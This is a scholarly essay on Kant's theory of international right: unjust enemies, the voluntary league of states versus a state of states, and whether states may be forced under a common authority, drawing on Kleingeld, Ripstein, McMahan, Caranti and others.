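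Kant is uneasy about the term even in §60. He calls "an unjust enemy in the state of nature" redundant, because the state of nature is itself a condition of injustice. He adds that I would do wrong to resist a just enemy, who would then not be my enemy. Williams infers that unjust enemies differ only in degree from states whose leaders are less cynical but still calculating. If so, governments should be slow to use the label, since many of them could be close to deserving it.

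Against a real unjust enemy, Kant limits the kinds of means states may use but not the amount of force. Poison is forbidden however dangerous the enemy is. Shell explains that the force need not be in proportion to the offence, because that requirement belongs to punishment and the aim here is self-preservation.

The victors may not divide the country among themselves and make the state disappear, since even a defeated people keeps its right to form a commonwealth. Prussia, Russia and Austria had finished dividing Poland in this way in 1795, two years before Kant published §60, although he does not mention Poland there. The victors may, however, have the people adopt a new constitution that makes war less likely. Kant's German is ambiguous on whether they may force the people to adopt it or may only let them. Williams reads the passage as saying that the victors give the state its constitution.

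This looks like a breach of the Preliminary Article against interfering by force in another state's constitution. Kant's explanation of that article suggests why he saw no conflict. He has in mind a state whose bad laws set its neighbours a bad example, which he says does them no harm. An unjust enemy does harm them, because it makes peace between them impossible.

### Ripstein and the case of Aggressor and Victim

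Ripstein has developed Kant's remarks into a general theory of war. In the University of Toronto interview *'Completely misunderstood'*, he says the distinctive wrong of war is that force decides everything, and the side that prevails need not be the side in the right. Death and destruction are not distinctive to war, he points out, because earthquakes and floods also cause them. His *Kant and the Law of War* uses the wrong of letting force decide as the standard for judging when states may fight, how they may fight, and what a victory changes.

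On his view, starting a war is always wrong because it creates a condition in which force decides. A state does no wrong by defending itself, since it is entitled not to have its laws subordinated to another's. A state also may not start a new war to undo the result of an old one, even if that result was unjust. This theory implies that it is wrong to attack a neighbour that has merely grown, so it is more consistent with Kant's appendix than with the third ground in §56.

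McMahan (2021), in *The Battle of the Lexicons*, used several hypothetical cases to argue against Ripstein's version of this position, which Ripstein had given in lectures published as *Rules for Wrongdoers*. In the main case, a state called Aggressor invades a state called Victim to annex its oilfields. Victim has secret military resources and will win if it fights, but Aggressor doesn't know this. Aggressor's constitution and institutions rest on an expansionist ideology, so it will almost certainly attack again unless Victim occupies it, disarms it and gives it a new government and constitution, as the United States did in Japan after 1945.

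McMahan first asks why Victim may fight at all. If letting force decide is the wrong, Victim takes part in it by fighting back, and because Victim is stronger, its force will determine the outcome. The invasion doesn't make fighting unavoidable, since Victim could resist without violence by appealing to the consciences of the invaders or of other countries. McMahan concludes that Ripstein's principle leads to pacifism, which he thinks is false.

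Kant has a fairly good answer to this. He holds that force used to stop a wrong is consistent with everyone's freedom, so he has no objection to force as such. If Victim relied on nonviolent resistance alone, its independence would last only if Aggressor or some third state had a change of heart. Kant's account of right is meant to rule out that kind of dependence on another's choice. But with this answer, the main wrong of aggression now becomes that it subjects one state to another's choice, and the fact that force decides follows from that.

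The occupation is harder to justify. If aggression is wrong because it subordinates one state's legal order to another's, Victim seems to do the same wrong when it rewrites Aggressor's constitution. Ripstein says that defence justifies only resistance to a condition in which force decides, so it appears that Victim's army would have to go home once it has driven the invaders out.

Kant's text permits more here than the principle McMahan attacks. A state organised around conquest looks very much like an unjust enemy, since peace would be impossible if every state adopted its maxim. Victim could then help bring about a constitution less favourable to war, provided that it did not annex the country and left Aggressor's people with a state of their own. But Victim would be acting on its own judgment that Aggressor is an unjust enemy, and an occupier with worse motives could make the same claim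 about a country that had merely lost a border war.

McMahan also disputes Ripstein's account of when states may intervene to rescue people. Ripstein allows intervention when a regime sinks into slavery, genocide or crimes against humanity, because he thinks no legal order is left there to subordinate. McMahan replies that slave states, including ancient Athens and the American South, have often had working legal systems. The objection is persuasive, because it seems odd for a government to lose its protection against intervention only if its courts have stopped working. Kant's own exception is narrower. He allows outsiders to help one side when a state has split into two parts that each claim the whole, because there is then no single state whose constitution they could violate.

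In another of McMahan's cases, Aggressor has weapons of mass destruction and threatens to destroy Victim's cities. Victim's soldiers lay down their arms and go home, and Aggressor annexes the country. Soon afterwards an earthquake destroys the weapons. The people of Victim could now drive the invaders out, and McMahan thinks they obviously may. Ripstein's rule against reopening past wars seems to forbid it, unless he says that the old war never ended. McMahan objects that such a serious question should not depend on when a war counts as over. Forst, in *Might and Right*, also finds a paradox here, because peace is meant to stop might from making right, yet it seems to require everyone to accept that might made right in the past.

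Kant partly supports the people of Victim. He says that conquest does not deprive a people of their political freedom. He also holds that a peace treaty wipes out all existing causes of war, but nobody in this case has signed one. The case would be harder if their frightened government had signed a treaty that gave up only the oilfields. Kant would apparently hold them to it, because the losing side usually signs a peace treaty out of fear of what would happen if it refused.

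## The voluntary league Kant proposed

A peace treaty ends one war but leaves the states that signed it without a common judge for their next dispute. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant therefore proposes a league of states whose purpose is to end all wars for good. States would join it voluntarily, and it would have no power to coerce them. In the same few pages, however, he says that reason requires states to submit to common laws backed by force, as individuals do. Readers have argued since the 1790s about whether he saw the league as the final goal or a step toward something stronger.

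### How the league would work

Kant explains the need for a league by comparing two promises. In the first, the members of a people say that there will be no war among them because they are forming a state. This promise has a clear basis, since a legislature, a government and courts will settle their disputes. In the second, a state says that there will be no war between it and its neighbours, although it recognises no authority above them. It isn't clear why anyone should rely on this promise, so Kant concludes that a free association of states has to stand in for the missing authority.

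The league would protect the freedom of each member and not acquire power for itself. In §54 of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant says members protect one another from outside attack but stay out of one another's internal disputes. He adds in §59 that they may not form a league to attack others or enlarge themselves. Any neighbouring state may join. The members may end the arrangement at any time, so Kant expects them to renew it now and then.

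Kant likens this league to the amphictyonies of ancient Greece, in which neighbouring communities shared the care of a temple. Capps and Rivers (2011), in *Kant's Concept of International Law*, quote the Athenian orator Aeschines on how one of them worked. Its twelve member tribes had two votes each, regardless of size. They had sworn not to destroy one another's cities or cut off their water, and to march against anyone who did. Because of this commitment to use force, the comparison fits Kant's league only in part.

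In §61 Kant describes the league more concretely, as a permanent congress of states. His model is the States-General, the assembly of the Dutch Republic at The Hague, in the first half of the eighteenth century. Most European courts, and even the smallest republics, took their complaints about hostilities there. Kant says Europe looked like a single federated state, which the parties accepted as umpire in their public disputes. The example is only partly encouraging, because he also says that governments later gave up the practice and the law of nations survived only in books.

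Kant contrasts a congress of this kind with the United States of America, whose union he calls indissoluble because it rests on a political constitution. Suppose two members of the congress bring it a dispute over a fishing ground, and it hears both sides and finds for one of them. The other may reject the finding or leave, and the congress may not send ships to make it comply. If the two were American states, a federal court could decide the case, and neither could escape the judgment by leaving the union.

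Kant says the league could begin with one country. If a powerful and enlightened people manages to form a republic, other states can gather around it, and the league can gradually spread to all states. *Kant's Theory of Peace* (Kleingeld, 2006) explains that he seems to have had France in mind. France had become a republic in 1792, and it made peace with Prussia and Spain in 1795, the year of Kant's essay. French armies had also been invading other countries, where most people did not feel liberated. Kant reportedly still hoped at the end of the decade that Napoleon would bring about perpetual peace.

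Commentators disagree about whether only republics may join. The second Definitive Article refers to a federalism of "free states", which, as Kleingeld notes, could mean either states under no binding international law or states with a rightful freedom like that of citizens in a republic. Capps and Rivers describe the league as a confederation of republics. Kant wanted every state to become a republic, but he says in §61 that every neighbouring state is free to join the congress and doesn't mention a test of its constitution, so an absolute monarchy could probably be a member.

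### From an enforceable federation to a league

Kant had earlier wanted a much stronger union of states. In the *Idea for a Universal History* of 1784, he argued that states should leave the state of nature as individuals do, by forming a federation that can enforce its laws. Even the smallest state would then get its security from "a united power" and from "decisions based on laws of a united will", in Kleingeld's translation, rather than from its own army or judgment.

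Kant built on a plan by the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French writer whose work Jean-Jacques Rousseau had summarised for a wider public. Saint-Pierre wanted the Christian rulers of Europe to set up a permanent senate and a court of arbitration, backed by an international army. In 1784 Kant, like Saint-Pierre, expected enlightened rulers to accept such a federation out of self-interest. But Kant was concerned with peace across the whole globe, not only in Europe.

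By 1793 Kant was less sure. In *Theory and Practice*, he says that the misery of constant war must eventually drive states into a common constitution, but that if this would endanger freedom by leading to a terrible despotism, they must instead form a federation under a law of nations they have agreed on. In 1795 he settled on a league without coercive powers as what states should form in practice, and he kept to this in 1797.

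Kant also changed his mind about whether states must first reform themselves or their relations with one another. In 1784 he thought that no state could perfect its own constitution until states had lawful relations with one another. In 1793 he reversed the order, so that states would have to become republics before there could be international peace. By 1795 he thought that neither could be complete without the other. Kleingeld links this change to the French Revolution, after which republican government became more and more central to Kant's political thought. The change makes sense up to a point, because if republics are peaceful by nature, as Kant had come to believe, then peace depends less on an international army.

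Kant argued that it is wrong to force states into a federation because they already have law within them and have "outgrown" this kind of coercion. The Revolution alone doesn't explain why he came to this view. Caranti's *The Kantian Federation* (2022) describes Kant as gradually giving up the strict analogy between states and individuals. Caranti thinks he did so for reasons of principle, and not merely because an enforceable federation seemed impractical.

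The change is easy to miss because Kant uses the same German word, *Bund*, for the enforceable federation of 1784 and for the league of 1795. Only the context shows which one he means.

### The "contradiction" in a state of states

In the second Definitive Article, Kant says that peoples should form a federation, but that it need not be a state of states, and that such a state would involve "a contradiction" (8:354). He explains that every state has a superior, who makes the law, and a people, who obey it, so many peoples inside one state would be one people. But international right concerns relations between peoples that form separate states.

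Although this looks like a proof that a state of states is impossible, Kant says at 8:357 that reason requires states to form one, and reason can hardly require something that makes no sense. H. B. Nisbet's widely used English translation encourages the impossibility reading by having Kant call the idea of an international state contradictory. Critics such as Wolfgang Kersting have found the supposed proof weak, since states could hand over their foreign affairs and keep control of everything else.

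Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, argues that Kant never meant to prove this. On her reading, the concept of a state of states is coherent. It conflicts only with an assumption of international right, which needs several states to govern, because a worldwide state of states would strictly be one state. She adds that if the concept were incoherent, Kant would have had no reason to mention that states are unwilling to form such a body, since its impossibility would already rule it out.

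This reading fits Kant's wording well, but it makes his argument seem rather trivial. If international right would have nothing to govern under a state of states, he could have described the law of a state of states instead. He uses a word for that law, *Völkerstaatsrecht*, in the *Doctrine of Right*. Kleingeld replies that Kant also wanted to keep states separate because he feared one of them would absorb the rest.

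Wyrębska-Đermanović (2019) gives a more demanding reading in *The World Republic, The State of States or The League of Nations?*, arguing that sovereignty, for Kant, can't be divided. A federal world state and a unitary one would then differ only in their internal organisation, because in both a single power is sovereign and the former states no longer are. Caranti makes the narrower claim that a state must keep exclusive control over its use of force toward outsiders to remain sovereign.

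The American union is a useful test of the two views. Virginia has its own legislature and courts, but it may not start a war with Spain. On Kersting's view, Virginia could still be a state that has handed over part of its sovereignty, whereas on Caranti's it stopped being sovereign when it gave up the power to make war. Kant doesn't discuss the point, but his remark that the Americans have a political constitution suggests that he thought they formed one state, which would favour Caranti's view. It wouldn't show that Kant objected to such unions, since he mentions the American one without criticising it.

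### Why universal monarchy is different

Kant uses the term "universal monarchy" for a world power that forms when one state outgrows the others and absorbs them. He says at 8:367 that separate states, even in a condition of war, are better than this. He thinks that a government's laws lose their force as its territory grows, and that the result is a "soulless despotism", which destroys the seeds of good and finally collapses into anarchy. He also thinks that differences of language and religion help to prevent universal monarchy by keeping peoples apart, while the growth of culture slowly brings them to agree more about principles.

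A state of states would preserve more than a universal monarchy would. If France had conquered all of Europe and governed it from Paris, the Danish state would have ceased to exist, and Danes would have lived under laws France made for its own purposes. In a state of states, Denmark would still exist as a member, and the members would make the common laws together. In the terms Kant uses for individuals, universal monarchy puts everyone under a unilateral will, whereas a state of states could express an omnilateral one.

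According to Kleingeld, who credits Sharon Byrd with the point, many commentators have mistaken Kant's attack on universal monarchy for an attack on every form of world government. She argues that the American philosopher John Rawls did this in *The Law of Peoples* when he borrowed Kant's reasons to reject world government. She is right that the passage about despotism concerns one state absorbing the rest. But laws might also lose their force over the huge territory of a state of states, even if every member had helped to make them, and in §61 Kant raises a similar problem about the size of a universal union.

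### A substitute for a world republic

In the most disputed passage, at the end of the second Definitive Article (8:357), Kant says that reason offers states only one way out of their lawless condition. They must give up their lawless freedom, get used to public laws that can coerce them, and form a state of states that grows until it includes all the peoples of the earth. But states don't want this, because of how they understand international right. He concludes that in place of a world republic, only "the negative surrogate of a lasting and continually expanding league", in Kleingeld's translation, can hold back the inclination to war, and that even then hostility may break out again at any time.

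Kant thus seems to give up what is right because governments dislike it. Only two years earlier, he had written *Theory and Practice* against the claim that something may be correct in theory but useless in practice. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in 1995 that Kant's own principles should have led him to propose a federation with coercive powers.

Many readers think Kant sincerely rejected a state of states. Wyrębska-Đermanović counts Katrin Flikschuh, Helga Varden and Howard Williams among those who think he proposed only the league. What Kant wrote in 1795 and 1797 supports this reading, because he never tells states there to set up anything stronger.

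Kant says that because states don't want a state of states, only a league can hold back war. Kleingeld points out that he doesn't tell anyone to abandon the idea of a state of states, or say that states will never want one. She concludes that the league is a first step. With less war, states could spend more on education and reform their constitutions. Citizens who had come to agree on principles of right might then choose a state of states. They would have to choose it freely, since on her reading forcing a people into a union violates its right to make its own laws. The philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte had already read Kant similarly in a review of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, presenting the league as an intermediate stage.

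Capps and Rivers think Kant wanted a loose league without coercive powers, not a world state, whether unitary or federal. In their view, this is the only form the international order can take as states become republics, and law can exist among republics without a global state, legislature or executive. They concede that Kant may be unable to rule out, as a matter of logic, all human beings uniting and replacing the existing legal orders. But they think his objections to this are more than practical, because they rest on moral obligations that republics must accept.

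This reading explains why Kant cared so much about whether states are republics, and it gives the league a value of its own. It is harder to reconcile with the word "surrogate", since people don't normally call the best possible arrangement a substitute, and with a footnote to the same passage. Kant suggests there that after giving thanks for a victory, a nation should hold a day of repentance, because the human race keeps committing the great sin of refusing a legal constitution among states. A defender of Capps and Rivers might say that the constitution Kant means is the league. But Kant blames states for refusing to submit to public laws, and the league has no such laws.

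Kleingeld also doubts that a league of republics could be enough by Kant's own standards. She argues that well-meaning states, like well-meaning people, need a common authority because they can honestly disagree.

Caranti agrees with Kleingeld that Kant never stopped thinking of a world republic, or a federation with coercive powers, as the only true guarantee of peace, but disagrees with her about why Kant nevertheless preferred the league. He distinguishes an empirical, a logical and a moral argument for the league, and finds the moral one strongest. That argument rests on each state's standing as a moral person, which in turn depends on the freedom of its citizens. Caranti thinks that a state can't share control over its use of force and remain sovereign, so a coercive federation would threaten to merge all states into one, just as a unitary world state would. On his reading, Kant chose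 the league to avoid this, and accepted that peace would be less secure.

### The idea that states can only approach

By 1797 Kant had a different reason for stopping short of a state of states. In §61 of the *Doctrine of Right*, he says that the universal union that would make states' rights conclusive would cover too vast a region for anyone to govern it or protect its members, and that several separate unions would bring back war. He concludes that perpetual peace is an "unachievable idea" (6:350, in the Cambridge translation that Caranti uses).

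Kant immediately adds, however, that states can keep coming closer to perpetual peace and that they have a duty to do so. They can have this duty even if they never fully achieve that peace, just as a city can be obliged to reduce deaths on its roads even if it will never get them down to zero.

It is harder to say what states should be approaching. If the goal is a state of states that includes everyone, progress toward it could eventually make things worse, because Kant thinks such a union becomes harder to govern as it grows. A union of fifty states might protect its members less well than one of ten. If the goal is peace, a league that prevents more and more wars is already bringing states closer to it. Kant's wording fits the second goal better. He says unions of states can promote a continual approach to perpetual peace, then describes such a union as a permanent congress that its members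 can dissolve.

Kleingeld reads the passage differently. She notes that Kant here calls the universal union a state of peoples, and argues that its size prevents it from being fully realised but doesn't make it any less an ideal. The comparison with road deaths is again fair, but only if each step toward a universal state of states is an improvement, and Kant doesn't say that it would be.

Wyrębska-Đermanović treats the objection about size as political advice that depends on experience rather than as a principle of right. When Kant was writing, a letter took weeks to cross the Atlantic, and a parliament for the whole world would have been hard to imagine. She argues that his objection may no longer apply if governments are now better able to maintain a legal order over large territories. This is a reasonable way to treat a claim about what governments can manage. Her argument would weaken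 the case against a state of states in §61, though it would not make states want one.

Caranti takes the passage to confirm that Kant's league never completely ends the state of nature between states, so Kant still needs rules about how to begin, fight and end wars. Even if every state became a republic, joined the league and respected the rights of foreign visitors, the league could fail and war could return.

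### What Kant finally wanted

Wyrębska-Đermanović thinks most of the apparent contradictions disappear once readers notice that Kant is answering different questions. He concludes that the pure concept of right requires a single world republic, but that applying it to a world that already contains many sovereign states leads to a voluntary federation. When he turns to politics and the course of history, he also considers other matters, such as whether a reform would come too early. This explains well how he can praise a world republic and recommend a league within a single passage, but it doesn't settle whether states should eventually try to replace the league.

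Kant's texts favour Kleingeld's view that he kept a state of states as an ideal. She can also cite *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone*, where he warns against a "premature" fusion of states, one that happens before people have become morally better. The warning would be odd if he thought that fusing states would always be harmful.

Kleingeld has less evidence for her claim that the league itself is a step toward a state of states. Kant describes the league as growing by gaining members, not powers. He doesn't say in the second Definitive Article or in §61 that it would turn into a state of states. Kleingeld quotes his hope that peaceful relations between distant parts of the world will bring humanity closer to a cosmopolitan constitution, but he says this about visitors and trade. She also quotes a remark at 8:379 that justice requires a state to unite with others for the lawful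 settlement of their conflicts. Kant may have been thinking of a state of states, but a congress that hears disputes would also fit the description.

Even if states wanted to take the further step, it isn't clear how they could. Caranti thinks Kant kept hoping that states might voluntarily dissolve themselves into a larger institution, but Caranti doubts they could do so without violating the basic rights of citizens who object. If six million citizens of a republic voted to join a world state and four million voted against, the four million would normally have to accept a law that the majority's representatives passed. But this law would abolish the state whose constitution gives the majority its authority.

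Wyrębska-Đermanović suggests that states can't dissolve themselves, but that all the people of the world, acting as world citizens, could found a republic that takes over from existing states without a return to the lawless state of nature. But she imagines a world where everyone already wants the new republic, so her proposal doesn't help with the four million who don't.

Kant says very little about how a state of states would divide power between the whole and its members. He also gives no way to tell when the world would be ready for one. He may not have thought these questions urgent, since, according to Kleingeld, he at one point expected the process to take thousands of years.

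## Whether states may be forced under a common authority

Suppose ten states agree to form a state of states, with common laws and an army to enforce them, and an eleventh refuses to join. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant denies that anyone may force a state to join (8:355–356). His account of individuals suggests otherwise, since he holds that individuals may force one another out of the state of nature.

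Kant argues that people in a lawless condition ought to leave it, but that this rule can't apply to states in the same way because they already have a legal constitution inside their borders. In his view, they have "outgrown" the coercion that others would use to bring them under a wider constitution based on those others' conception of right.

It isn't obvious why a state's internal legal order should matter here, because its own courts, however good, can't settle its disputes with neighbouring states, which is the problem a common authority would solve. Similarly, a man with an orderly household still has to accept a court's ruling about his neighbour's fence.

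Kant is slightly clearer in a preparatory note (23:168), which Kleingeld quotes. He says that states may resist others who try to force them into a federation, because public law already exists within them, while none exists among individuals in the state of nature. This permission to resist makes the ban quite strong, because if the ten states had a right to force the eleventh in, the eleventh would have to give way, as a debtor must when the court's officers arrive.

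### Kleingeld's explanation

Kleingeld begins with what people gain when someone forces them into a state. Suppose the strongest family on an island makes every other family accept its eldest son as ruler, and he governs badly. Kant thinks the islanders are still closer to justice than before, because they now have some public law and previously had none. A despotic state can also reform itself in time.

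The situation is different if the island already contains several states, because force can then destroy existing law, whereas among individuals it brings law where there was none. A state strong enough to make the others join a federation will probably write the federal constitution, and its strength is no sign that it is the fairest of them. The weakest state might be a republic whose citizens elect their lawmakers and publish what they like. If federal law closes their newspapers and puts a governor over their assembly, the citizens lose rights they already had.

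Kleingeld thinks Kant's reason for opposing compulsion can't be that it is too dangerous. Kant never gives that reason, and a ban based on danger would have exceptions that he doesn't accept. If the risk to freedom made it wrong to force a republic into a despotic federation, the prospect of more freedom would make it right for strong republics to force a despotism into a decent one.

Kleingeld's own explanation depends on Kant's idea of a state, which is ideally a union of people who live under laws they give themselves. Outsiders who push such a people into a federation decide for them which laws they will live under, even if the laws are good. She accepts that people under a brutal ruler may well want to be rid of him, but that doesn't mean they want to join this particular federation, with its particular idea of justice, and they may want to decide that for themselves. She therefore considers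 it paternalistic to force a people to join for their own good. She cites failed attempts by revolutionary France, the Soviet Union and the United States to impose republican or democratic government abroad.

Kleingeld's reading makes good use of the end of Kant's parenthesis. After saying that states have outgrown coercion, Kant adds that the coercion would follow "their" conceptions of right, and Kleingeld takes "their" to refer to the states doing the coercing. The ten states and the eleventh may all want justice and still disagree about, for example, whether a federation may tax its members' harbours.

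On this view, the ten states may not force the eleventh into their federation, whether its government is protecting its citizens from a federation that would oppress them or is just jealous of its own power. Kleingeld adds that Kant thinks states have a duty to join the voluntary league, so a government that also stays out of the league is doing wrong, although nobody may compel it to join.

Her explanation is weak because individuals also have a claim to govern themselves. When a hermit's neighbours force him into their state, he has to live under other people's laws and their idea of justice. They force him because nobody's rights against him are secure while he stays outside. Since they aren't doing it for his own good, the objection to paternalism doesn't help him. The ten states can give the same justification for forcing the eleventh to join them.

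Kleingeld's appeal to self-government therefore depends on her earlier point about existing law. The hermit has only his private judgment to lose, while the people of the eleventh state have an assembly and courts that already make and apply law for all of them. Outsiders who override those institutions replace a public will with a unilateral one. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it protects a state only to the extent that the state really has such institutions.

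### Why compulsion between states means war

The essay *International Right and Kant's World-Federation* supports the ban with a different argument. Compelling a state usually means fighting it, so a right to compel states would be a right to wage war to end war. Kant thinks a government may send its citizens to war only if they consent, and the essay extends this to the citizens of a world state. If they do consent, an alliance of states can fight the war without a world state.

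The essay is right that coercing a state is very different from arresting a person, since police can arrest a thief without attacking his neighbors. But the argument from consent applies only to the attackers. If the citizens of all ten states vote for the war, they agree to risk their own lives and money, but their vote gives nobody the authority to rule the people of the eleventh state.

The essay also argues that states need a common authority less than individuals do. Domestic law has to settle property, contracts and civil relationships, while international right aims only to end war. Hobbes similarly wrote that kings face each other like gladiators but still protect their subjects' industry, so lawlessness among kings causes less misery than lawlessness among private people.

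That may make a common authority less urgent, but states' rights would remain unsettled even if they never fought. *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* treats peace as a consequence of Kant's larger aim of bringing every kind of conflict between people under law. If that is right, states need a common authority even in peacetime.

### The case for compulsion

Byrd and Hruschka (2012) make the most direct argument for compulsion in *International and cosmopolitan law*, a chapter of their commentary on the *Doctrine of Right*. They think Kant's ideal is a state of nation states whose courts can enforce their judgments, and they apply much of what he says about individuals to states. In their view, the authority to force others out of the state of nature is a kind of preventive defence. Kant says in §42 that everyone is presumed bad until he gives security for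 the opposite, and Byrd and Hruschka argue that people give this security only by submitting to common law.

In *Coercion and the State*, a review of Byrd and Hruschka's commentary, Varden (2011) doubts that the presumption of badness can justify so much force. Byrd and Hruschka hold that people can in principle act justly toward one another without a state, and that the state mainly makes their rights secure. Locke also thought that justice was possible in the state of nature. He concluded that people who stay there may be foolish but wrong nobody, so nobody may make them leave. Varden argues that Byrd and Hruschka need the presumption to avoid this conclusion, although they describe the presumption as moral or as a rule of prudence. The review *Kant's Doctrine of Right*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds that Kant's argument in §44 doesn't depend on people being bad.

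The presumption is also awkward to apply to states. The eleventh state has a small army, while the ten now jointly command a very large one. If the eleventh has to prove its good intentions, so do the ten. Byrd and Hruschka could reply that the ten give security by offering the eleventh equal membership under laws that bind all eleven. But somebody has to decide whether the terms are equal, and no court can do so before the eleventh joins.

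Byrd and Hruschka's better evidence is in the *Doctrine of Right*. In §53 Kant lists a right of states to compel each other to leave the condition of war and form a constitution that will establish lasting peace. At the start of §55 he mentions the right of free states to go to war, perhaps to bring about a condition closer to a rightful one. He published both remarks in 1797, two years after he wrote that states had outgrown such coercion, so neither remark can be left over from the enforceable federation he favoured in 1784.

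The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks only half a sentence in §55 suggests that states may fight a war to bring their neighbours under law, and that it isn't at all clear Kant allows this. The remark in §53 is harder to dismiss. But Kant there classifies the right to compel as part of right after war, so he may mean that a state can demand a lasting settlement from a defeated enemy, not that it can start a war to obtain one. In the next section he describes a league that its members may leave at any time, and it would be strange to conquer a country to make it join such a league.

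The footnote about lawless neighbours in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:349) may also support compulsion. Kant says I may require a person "(or a people)" in a mere state of nature to enter a common legal condition with me or move away. Kleingeld thinks states have no such right against each other. The words in parentheses are a problem for her unless Kant means a people without a state, which is a natural reading of "a mere state of nature". A state also can't move away, so it lacks the alternative to joining that a person has.

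In *Theory and Practice*, Kant says that war must eventually drive states into a common constitution, "even against their will". This is a prediction about what war will do to states, and it doesn't follow that one state may force another to join. Similarly, a drought can force a farmer to sell his land without giving his neighbour the right to force him to sell it.

### A world state founded by the strong

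Thomas Carson takes the comparison with individuals further than most of Kant's critics do. In a passage Kleingeld quotes, he says nations are unlikely ever to agree on one form of world government, but they don't need to. It would be enough if all the great powers, or all the nuclear powers, agreed to form a world state and then compelled the other nations to join.

The proposal has some appeal if the alternative is nuclear war, which would also kill people in countries that had no part in the conflict. Kleingeld replies that the citizens of the other countries would lose political self-government, and that a world state founded in this way would be despotic from the start. The nuclear powers' agreement would also be unilateral toward everyone else, since they would be choosing a constitution for most of the world's states because they had the weapons to impose it.

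Kleingeld gives Carson some credit for consistency. Most writers who want Kant to treat states exactly like individuals also want states to join the world federation voluntarily and leave when they like, which Kant never allows individuals to do.

The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil argues that a federal world state founded by force could be rightful. Kant's view of existing states gives this some support. He warns subjects against investigating how their state began in order to decide whether to obey it, since it may have begun in conquest. William of Normandy took England by force in 1066, but nobody concludes from this that English courts lack authority today.

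This doesn't show that anyone may start such a conquest, because a state can have authority now even if its founders did wrong. So Pallikkathayil could be right about the world state, and Kleingeld could also be right that nobody may use force to found one.

But Pallikkathayil also argues that states can't contract themselves out of existence, which is a problem for anyone who hopes they will form a world state by agreement. On Ripstein's account of treaties, a government can't sign away its people's power to make law. So if joining a world state means giving up that power, even a willing government can't join by treaty. The peoples themselves would have to found the world state, which leaves the problem of citizens who vote against it. If peoples can't rightfully found one either, a world state could begin only with a wrong, even if it later became rightful. A federation that left each member's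 lawmaking power largely intact might avoid this problem, if sovereignty can be divided that way.

Alyssa Bernstein agrees with Kleingeld that Kant opposes war as a means to peace, but she doesn't think paternalism explains why he would oppose coercing a state into a federation. She objects that Kleingeld takes up this question without first asking when states may coerce one another at all. This is a fair criticism, since Kant lets states use force for other purposes, such as recovering a province that a neighbour has seized. The ban on forcing states into a federation therefore can't be a ban on all force between states.

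The difference may be in how much the force is meant to achieve. When a state retakes its province, it has achieved its aim, and its neighbour still makes its own laws. But a state forced by war to join the federation has to obey it from then on, even in matters unrelated to the original quarrel.

### A republic forced in by despots

Suppose three kings with large armies form a federation and order a small republic to join it. The kings make the federal laws together and carry them out themselves. Under Kleingeld's explanation, the kings clearly may not force the republic to join. The republic's citizens would lose laws they had made, and might also lose their elections and newspapers.

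Treating states exactly like individuals leads to a much stranger result. If any common authority is better than none, the citizens of the republic ought to accept rule by the three kings, just as the islanders ought to accept rule by the strongest family's son.

Byrd and Hruschka can avoid this. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think Kant forbids revolution only in a juridical state, and not in a despotic one, where the government both makes and carries out the laws. By that standard the kings' federation isn't a juridical state either, so forcing the republic into it wouldn't bring the republic under juridical law.

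The disagreement returns if the kings improve their offer by setting up separate federal courts and giving the republic one vote out of four. The three unelected kings could still outvote the republic on everything. Under Kleingeld's explanation, they still may not force it to join, but under Byrd and Hruschka's, it now seems that they may.

### A despotism forced in by republics

Suppose five republics form a federation with an elected assembly and fair courts. A dictator in a neighboring country rules by decree and jails his critics, but he hasn't attacked anyone. The republics could defeat his army in a week. If they then made his country a member, its people would have votes and fair trials for the first time.

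This case is the hardest for Kleingeld, because the people have very little self-government for the republics to override. She would say that they still haven't agreed to join this federation. But the republics could remove the dictator, hold a free vote on membership, and withdraw if the people voted against it. Nobody would have to live under federal laws the country hadn't accepted. Her argument about compulsory membership gives no clear reason against this plan.

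Kant's fifth Preliminary Article forbids forcible interference in another state's constitution. Kant warns that outsiders who interfere in an independent people's struggles make the autonomy of every state insecure. If republics overthrew a dictator, they would be deciding by themselves that his government was bad enough to remove, and states with worse motives could make the same claim about a government that merely annoyed them. This is a strong argument for the rule, although the rule does little for the people the dictator has jailed.

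The republics have more freedom to act if the dictator attacks them or if his conduct makes him an unjust enemy. They would then be responding to what he had done to other states, but Kant would still require them to leave his people a state of their own.

### A territory with no functioning government

Suppose, finally, that a government has collapsed. The courts have closed, nobody collects taxes, and the army has broken up into gangs that raid villages on both sides of the border. The reason Kant gives in his preparatory note no longer applies, because there is no public law for outsiders to override. The inhabitants are in a state of nature with one another, and neighbouring states can argue, as Kant does in his footnote, that the lawlessness of such neighbours is a threat to them.

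Kant is less clear about what the neighbours may demand. His footnote mentions a common legal condition "with me", which could mean that they may take the territory into their own federation. But he sums up by saying that all people who can affect one another must belong to some civil constitution. The inhabitants could meet this requirement by founding their own state, which would give the neighbours a government to deal with instead of gangs. The neighbours would then no longer have to force the territory to become a province of their federation in order to end the lawlessness inside it.

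Kant's rejection of the excuses for colonies adds another limit, because it also covers settlers who choose to move near a people with no prospect of a civil union and then use force to bring it under law (§15 of the *Doctrine of Right*). The settlers could have stayed at home, whereas the villagers across the border can't help living where they do. So even if neighbours may act in a collapsed state, a distant power can't gain the same right by landing troops there and then objecting to its new neighbours.

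It can be hard to tell whether a country still has public law. Somalia's central government fell in 1991, but clan elders and Islamic courts went on settling disputes in much of the country. Kant's exception for a state that has split in two is just as hard to apply, because he says that outsiders violate a people's rights if they intervene while its internal conflict is undecided. A government that wants to intervene will be tempted to say that the split has already happened.

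### What the ban leaves states free to do

The ban covers forcing states into a common authority. The ten states may still make membership attractive, for example by lowering tariffs for one another. If the eleventh loses customers as a result, it has no right to complain, because it had no right to those customers. Kant also says that states can and ought to demand that their neighbours join them in a constitution that guarantees everyone's rights. But if the ten blockade the eleventh's ports until it joins, they are using force, even if they call it a demand.

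The ban also stops applying once a state has joined. If the eleventh voluntarily enters a state of states, the federal courts may enforce their rulings against it, including those it voted against. Joining is therefore a much more serious decision than joining Kant's league, and a cautious government has a fairly good reason to refuse.

Bad governments clearly benefit from protection against being forced under a common authority. Kleingeld denies that Kant is defending the selfish policies of imperfect states, and she is right that on her reading the protection is for the people, not the ruler. A dictator can't use it to justify how he treats his subjects, but it makes him safer, and he is the person most likely to invoke it.

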